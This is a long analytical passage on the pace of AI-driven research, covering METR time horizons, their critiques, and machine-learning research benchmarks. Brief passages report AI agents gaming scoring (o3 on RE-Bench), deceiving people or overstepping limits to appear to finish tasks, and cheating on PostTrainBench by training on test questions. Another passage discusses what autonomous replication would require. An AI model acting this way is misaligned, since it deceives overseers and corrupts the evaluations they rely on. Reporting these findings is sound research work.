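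Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas rule that weights the two equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. If AI has increased only labour, the labour uplift must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to stay at the new pace. If Anthropic's total research input used to double every year, it must now double two and a half times a year to sustain algorithmic progress at 2.5 times the old rate. If staff and computing power grow only as before, AI must supply the difference, and on the square-root rule the labour uplift would have to double every four months. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be around ten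 times, with a wide margin either way.

Cotra means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, since they would have to divide up the work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

She notes that ten is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. The agreement is less impressive because it is unclear what the staff meant. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the figure could mean several very different things. Redwood guessed that the gain, in Cotra's sense of people working faster at everything, was about 1.55-fold.

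Other estimates of the uplift needed to double progress vary. METR guessed about 3.5 times in an earlier note. Redwood Research gets 5.3, because it raises labour to the power 0.55 where Cotra uses 0.5, and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. Redwood puts the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eight. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, which implies about 40.

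Much of this spread comes from the weight on labour. Redwood Research considers powers of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with its other assumptions unchanged these give 3.7 and 21 respectively. Anthropic's figure would need a power of about 0.25, at which even a tenfold gain in labour would not quite double algorithmic progress. If labour and experiments are strict complements, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no increase in labour alone could have doubled overall progress. A doubling that really came from AI labour would therefore be good evidence against the tightest bottlenecks.

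The starting figure is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. That range alone puts the labour uplift anywhere from about 2 to 16, before the allowance for harder ideas and with algorithms accounting for two-thirds of progress. METR also guessed that only about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone would then have made progress 1.7 times as fast. On Cotra's square-root rule, this lowers the uplift from about 6 to about 4.

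That is still far more than they had expected. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. Either METR's estimate is too high, or some of the main quantities in their model, which is among the most detailed of this feedback loop, were badly wrong.

The assumption that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before is probably the most likely to be false. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. He calculates that if computing power grew in proportion to the researchers' speedup, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Under Redwood Research's formula, when labour and experiments grow together, making algorithmic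 progress 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5 times the labour, instead of 5.3 times.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from the incentive to buy it, but measuring it would be better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and repeated snapshots could help settle the question. The distinction between better software and more computing power matters for a self-sustaining loop because better software can add AI researchers in a day, while new chips take money, factories and time. AI arguably still deserves some credit for computing power that was worth buying only because of AI.

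A doubled pace also doesn't show that r is above one. Anthropic still has human researchers and a growing supply of chips, so it could sustain some acceleration even if automated research would gradually slow down with fixed computing power. Progress that kept speeding up while computing power grew at its old rate would be much stronger evidence of a runaway. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

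## Task length measured over time, 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizons form the longest public record of how AI systems have improved at whole tasks. The series starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Supporters of the gradual view rely on this series more than on any other evidence. A large jump in general skill between 2019 and 2026 should be visible in the series, but each point is calculated, so what looks like a jump depends partly on the method.

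### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six take people 30 seconds or less, 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are machine-learning research problems that take about a working day.

Next, METR estimates how long each task takes a person. Experts usually make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, nobody produced a usable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

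METR then connects an AI model to tools, adjusts the set-up on separate practice tasks, and runs the agent on each test task, usually six to eight times. METR also has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives h, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent succeeds at 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour and 11 minutes.

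Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get a 95% interval, it repeatedly redraws the families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time. To get the doubling time, it plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an observed result rather than an assumption of the method.

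### The series so far

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

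In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured 14 of the original 33 models again, and the estimates moved noticeably:

| Model | Released | Original tasks (95% interval) | Revised tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 h (0.5 to 1.6) | 1.0 h (0.5 to 1.8) |
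| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 h (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | 12 h (5.3 to 66) |

The earlier figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 comes from the original tasks. On the revised tasks, the model's horizon was more than an hour longer. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, or just over six months, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months.

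The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model had succeeded at nearly every task in the set and few were left to show its limit. METR's first estimate had been even higher. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its warning about horizons above 16 hours came in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

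METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than any of the old ones, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the other tasks, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete work that takes a person about a working week, and the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

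The new figure fits the old series reasonably well. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours a little over six months later. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time.

### A bend in the trend

METR's new tasks show clearly faster progress since 2023, but its original tasks did not, although it tested much the same models on both. On the new tasks, the 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. On the original tasks, the interval was 129 to 211 days, which includes it. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

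The doubling time also depends on the starting date. GPT-4's horizon hardly changed between its March and November 2023 versions, going from 3.5 minutes to 3.6. Up to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every five months if measured from the earlier version, but about every 3.8 months if measured from the later one, which leaves out eight months of almost no growth. METR's fastest figure, a doubling every 89 days, covers models since 2024 and so also leaves out that period. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update is longer than that, so it isn't evidence that progress has sped up again.

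Other measures also support an acceleration. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found a clear one in several of the four measures it examined, at about the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It suggests that the speed-up may apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier to use because a computer can check the answers. If so, part of the faster rate may be temporary, because a company can go from using a little of its computing power for reinforcement learning to using a lot only once.

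The change also seems to have been gradual. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was two to four hours, and he saw no very large jumps that year. The absence of a leap is useful evidence because people had a specific reason to expect one.

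The shape of the curve is a limited guide to future task lengths. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis mentioned earlier, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable trends to the January 2026 data. All four matched the existing data about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

After a step, progress continues at its old pace from a higher level, whereas a bend changes the pace itself. The last reliable gap on METR's chart, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, looks a little like a step. The horizon more than doubled in two and a half months, when the trend since 2023 predicted growth of about 50%. But the low end of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.3 hours, almost exactly Opus 4.5's horizon.

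We can't tell from the time horizons whether Mythos Preview was a jump in ability, because it came out just as the supply of sufficiently long tasks ran out. The evidence for a jump is instead the model's 16-point gain on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, described earlier. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of that index and thought it fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Dprkay accepts METR's analysis that a jump alone can't explain the data, since later models did not return to the old pace.

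With so few models, a step followed by a mild bend is hard to distinguish from a sharper bend with no step. The commenter had also expected a jump before drawing the lines. Even if the step was real, it was small by historical standards. At the old rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about six of the 16 points in the same time. The other ten equal seven or eight months of progress at that rate, while AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology of at least ten years' worth of earlier progress.

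### The human times

Nathan Witkin, the chart's harshest critic, objects above all to the human completion times in *Against the METR graph*. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional contacts. For the 97 tasks that made up most of the original set, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so most of them would still have earned more by working slowly. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had hired.

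The usual reply is that such errors move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every human completion time is ten times too long, every horizon is also ten times too long, and models reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is a delay of about 14 months.

Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. Knowing the field saves little time on a one-minute task but could save a great deal on a ten-hour one. If METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for ten-hour tasks, then agents that seemed to progress from one-minute to ten-hour tasks (9.2 doublings) only reached two-hour tasks (6.9 doublings). A measured doubling time of 4.3 months would then become about 5.7 months. Progress would be slower than METR estimates, but still fast and roughly exponential.

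Witkin also complains that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

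This is a good answer to most, but not all, of Witkin's complaints about the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true trend would be faster than METR's, which is the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

### Choices in the calculation

METR's note on its modelling assumptions shows how uncertain the latest horizons are. METR estimates that four out of five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. One rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. Also leaving out the public tasks lowers it to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

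With a logistic curve, a model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, with its other results unchanged, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on very easy tasks make all of it shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. The longest tasks take 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the far end of the curve. METR also lists as a limitation that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

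These corrections matter more for judging one model than for judging the trend. Lowering Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes removes about two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. But the corrections weaken the case for a sudden jump at Opus 4.6. Its corrected horizon is about one and a half times the five hours METR had found for Opus 4.5, the increase the trend predicted, although Opus 4.5's horizon might need correcting too.

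### Whether every doubling is the same size

Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, so they cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first is much easier. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and let the relationship take whatever shape fitted best. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

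Their curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed.

The flat stretch may come from how people spend their time on short tasks. Witkin cites METR's observation that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead would make easy tasks look longer without making them harder for an AI model.

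Whatever its cause, a flat stretch works like a small capability threshold. Once a model is good enough for a typical 2-minute task, it is nearly good enough for a typical 30-minute one, so a slight gain in skill greatly lengthens its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should rise in a straight line with length for tasks longer than the present ones. If week-long and three-month tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a week to three months. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. The existing data can't show which will happen.

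The flat stretch doesn't explain the recent bend, however. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without using the flat stretch. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so the bend appears in both. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may track this general ability more closely than the length of task a model can do.

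Gregory Lewis, another critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, doubts that any such score can show how fast AI is improving. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Someone who answers six questions out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four. If hours were the true unit of capability, the seven-hour gain in task length from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this absurd result, but nothing about AI makes a doubling the true unit either.

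On this view, the steady rise in the Epoch index and the steepening rise in task length, measured in hours, show much the same trend on different scales. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, but neither independently confirms the other, because people design benchmarks to challenge the models available at the time, and this could distort both measures in the same way. The smoothness of the trends may also come from how progress is measured.

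Lewis is right that the chart can't show whether intelligence itself is growing smoothly, if that question has an answer. But people who use or defend against AI care about the work it can do, and hours of expert work are a meaningful unit for that. Changing the scale doesn't change which tasks a model completes. The horizons also describe only the kind of task METR used. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its tasks and human completion times.

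Progress looks much more abrupt on a different measure. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR understates progress towards human level by requiring the same success rate at every task length, when people also fail more often at long tasks. One can instead measure the longest tasks on which an agent succeeds at least as often as a person. Suppose human experts have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and their success rate falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer (β = 0.4), while the agent's falls faster (β = 0.6). Each doubling of the agent's horizon on METR's chart then multiplies the new measure by eight. An agent with a two-hour horizon matches people on tasks of up to 3.6 hours, one with a four-hour horizon on tasks of up to 28 hours, and one with an eight-hour horizon on tasks of up to 228 hours.

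The slopes in this example are invented. The new measure can become infinite if the agent's curve becomes as shallow as the human one. It is also very sensitive to how well METR measured people's success on long tasks, and the argument's author accepts that METR needs better human data. But the example shows how AI could overtake people on long tasks quite suddenly while its 50% horizon kept doubling at the usual rate.

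### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions, automatic scoring and no other agents. Few of them limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and their surroundings don't change unless the agent changes them. Witkin points out that when METR scored its original tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but METR still warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

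More recent results show that the gap remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, Naam estimates that the leading model should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's chart. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

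These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in skill. Naam derived the horizons from scores on the Epoch index rather than using METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, no agent can exceed 80% success at any length. Still, the difference is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on the METR trend.

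The exponential trend may apply more widely than any particular time horizon. METR found similar growth in several other fields, although their horizons were very different, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. On tasks that involved understanding video, however, METR found that the time a task takes a human hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

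METR's tasks lack the features that are important for autonomous replication. A program that tries to keep itself running has limited money, faces people who want to stop it, and may not survive one serious mistake. The steady improvement on METR's tasks is evidence that the programming skill it needs has improved gradually, but poor evidence about whether the other abilities it needs will arrive gradually or suddenly.

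### How large a jump could go unnoticed

Up to GPT-5, METR's intervals extended roughly a factor of two in either direction, so a model that suddenly managed tasks ten times as long as its predecessor's would have stood out. None did. This counts against the view that general skill at computer work jumps whenever someone finds a missing piece. Developers introduced reasoning models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning during this period, and the trend became steeper without a sudden jump.

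By early 2026 the chart could no longer rule out such a leap. Ten times Opus 4.5's horizon is 53 hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6. The intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about differences between models, because the models all attempt the same tasks. METR's longer tasks should restore some of the lost precision, but the new chart will need several generations of models before it can show a bend or a step.

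Averaging hides abrupt changes in individual tasks, so an ability that depended on one task could appear between two releases without noticeably moving the trend line.

The chart also cannot show a jump in consequences, such as the point when each copy of an agent can pay for more than one successor. To date such a change from the line, a reader would need to know how long the tasks required for replication are and how reliably an agent must complete them.

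## Benchmarks of machine-learning engineering and research, 2023 to 2026

METR's time horizons average over many kinds of work, so they can't show which parts of a researcher's job agents do well. Other benchmarks test those parts separately, from solving a well-defined problem to deciding what to study. If independent research arrives suddenly, it will most likely be because agents that were already good at the other parts overcame a weakness in one.

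### Engineering on a given problem

Engineering is the easiest part of machine-learning research to test, because someone else has already chosen the problem, the data and the scoring method. In 2023, Stanford researchers built MLAgentBench, an early test of this kind. Their GPT-4 agent succeeded about nine times in ten on old, well-known data sets but never on the newest research problems.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given data set. An agent has up to 24 hours to prepare the data, train models and submit its predictions. OpenAI then checks where the result would have placed on the original leaderboard. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% in contests with at least 1,000 teams, and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. At first, the best system won at least a bronze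 in 16.9% of the competitions. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that writes many candidate solutions and keeps refining the best ones.

By February 2026 the best entry on OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* leaderboard, a system called Disarray, had won medals in 77.8% of the competitions overall, 91% of the easiest and 71% of the hardest. It combined four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another entry, LoongFlow, reached 62.7% overall using only Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

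A steady fall in the error rate can produce a rise that looks this sudden, because errors compound. If each competition is a chain of steps and any mistake causes failure, going from 16.9% to 77.8% requires an error rate per step about seven times lower, or 2.8 halvings. The rise took about 16 months, so the error rate would have halved roughly every five and a half months. METR's time horizons were doubling at about the same pace.

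Some of the gain probably didn't come from the models. The leaderboard lists known leakage for both Disarray and LoongFlow, which usually means that information about the answers reached the agent. Researchers also raised the medal rate on the 22 easiest competitions from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving the agent's search, which is how it chose and revised candidate solutions.

Agents did far worse in a specialised field. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) gave them complete medical-imaging challenges, from preparing the data to submitting a result. They tested three agent programs, including AIDE, with models such as GPT-5, and most entries ranked in the 0th percentile of human experts. They blame gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering. High Kaggle scores therefore don't carry over to every field, though the difference may have narrowed since, because the models tested were older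 than those at the top of the Kaggle leaderboard.

### Experts and agents on the same clock

Kaggle competitors choose how long to work, so a medal doesn't represent a fixed amount of human effort. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and agents the same amount of time on seven open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip. It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

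When each side had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but gained less from extra time. They did better when they made several separate attempts and kept the best, but The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode on the results, *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, notes that they still fell short of the top experts.

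METR later included all seven problems in its original set of time-horizon tasks. By January 2026, it had relatively few tasks of any kind left that the newest models couldn't do (METR 2026). Experts therefore probably no longer lead at eight hours, but this doesn't show how long they would now need to pull ahead.

METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the crossing point in money instead of hours, counting human labour, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments. The "expenditure horizon" is its name for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

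If this budget rose steadily, companies would have a reason to give agents larger and larger projects and keep the biggest for people. Agents would then take over research gradually, though it could still happen quickly.

Open-ended problems also give agents more opportunities to cheat. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. In spring 2026, METR's *Progress Report* still found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. A score that hasn't been checked for cheating can therefore make an ability seem to arrive earlier and more suddenly than it did.

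### Reproducing published work

A researcher reproducing a paper at least knows what the answer should look like. An agent's performance depends heavily on how much it can check along the way.

The simplest research task is to rerun a paper's own code and reproduce its results. CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2024, tests this on 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent initially completed 21% of the tasks at the hardest level. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the Princeton team's own agent software, but 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as programming agents. After the team corrected grading errors, the score rose to 95%, and they declared the benchmark solved. The rise from 42% to 95% came from changes to the agent software and the grading, with the same model, but on a plot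 of the scores alone it could look like a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, is much harder. The agent must reproduce 20 prominent machine-learning papers from their text, writing all the code itself. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the papers into 8,316 smaller requirements, so an agent gets credit for partial success. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 model reached 27%. The model led at first but fell behind after about a day, much as agents had on RE-Bench.

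In MirrorCode, a newer benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found that by mid-2026 agents could complete some rebuilds that would take a person weeks. An agent rebuilding a program can check its work against a precise target, whereas someone reproducing a paper from its text may have to wait for a long training run and still not know whether a poor result comes from a mistake or from a detail the paper left out.

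### Improving a training method

Improving how AI models learn is closer to what AI companies pay researchers to do. People usually still choose the measure of success, but nobody knows in advance which change will work.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent edit the code for training a language model, run a five-minute experiment and keep any change that helps. Over about two days an agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked. Together these changes cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This was real progress because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but he supplied the code, the measure of success and the instructions.

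Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a similar test in which a model must speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of an expert's work. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, Opus 4.5 about 17-fold that November, and Opus 4.6 about 34-fold in February 2026. The improvement was very fast, but no single release accounts for all of it. The test also stopped being useful as a warning once models had far exceeded the fourfold mark.

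Agents have more trouble when they must also choose the training data and the method. In PostTrainBench, released in March 2026, an agent has ten hours and one graphics chip to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a given test. The best agent averaged 23%, against 51% for the versions that the models' developers released. The developers had far more time and computing power, so this isn't a fair comparison of agents and researchers. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions when they could concentrate on a single skill. One raised a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%. But some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had trained.

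METR often tests Anthropic's models before release, and one of its tests is a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR still judged it roughly on trend. By September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results can be clearly checked. It based this mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it, which is narrow evidence for a jump. METR also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

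METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead measures people and AI working together. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task, but repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains come steadily or in steps, even after models become too good for benchmarks that test them without people.

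### Systems that write papers and find algorithms

Several systems connect these steps and produce a finished piece of research. The important question about each is what people still had to supply.

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers for about $15 each. It started from working code that people supplied for each research area. A second version, in 2025, no longer needed that code. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. People had chosen the topic and the three papers, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

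Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. People chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the answers. Automatic scoring replaced much of the judgement a scientist would otherwise need, because AlphaEvolve could try thousands of bad ideas and waste only computing time.

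By 2026 people were giving AI systems less help with research. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that beat one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Mythos 5 therefore did without most of the engineering help that the first AI Scientist needed. But Anthropic doesn't explain what the "high-level" input was, and a few sentences from an expert can settle the hardest question in a project.

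Political science has changed in much the same way. In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall had an AI system collect data, analyse it and write up a study, and he thought the result was a very big deal. By November the same exercise felt "almost trivial", according to *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026). Hall and Myers wanted to know whether AI could also come up with the research question.

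### Tests of judgement

A judgement task has no quick, clear signal of success, so an agent can't solve it by trying answers until a program accepts one. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

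These tasks cover two parts of judgement, having a good idea and recognising one. Recognising good ideas may matter more than it seems to, because a model that could do it reliably could generate hundreds of research ideas and throw away the bad ones, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

Models have improved at test design, even though their designs were still not useful to METR. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at this work, while it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably the bar marks competent work, and METR's researchers would only use a design that was better than what they already had.

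Mythos 5 showed similar weaknesses on an open-ended research task set by METR, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for biology research. Graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. But no team using any model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating the novelty of small variations on existing work, and said that earlier models had the same problem. In this exercise, at least, the amount of work models could do grew much faster than their ability to judge which work was worth doing.

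Hall and Myers compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. Judgement therefore seems to be several skills, some of which AI systems already have at an expert's level. The comparison is demanding, since few human researchers choose better questions than a leader in their field.

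### Is judgement the missing piece?

Agents are very good at work that a computer can check but still poor at choosing what to work on. Supporters of the threshold view can point to this gap, which closely resembles the one in their missing-piece argument. By the earlier arithmetic on automation, the last few tasks left to people have the largest effect on the speed of research. If choosing research directions is one of those tasks, a model that learned to do it could speed up research enormously, even if it was only slightly better than its predecessor at everything else.

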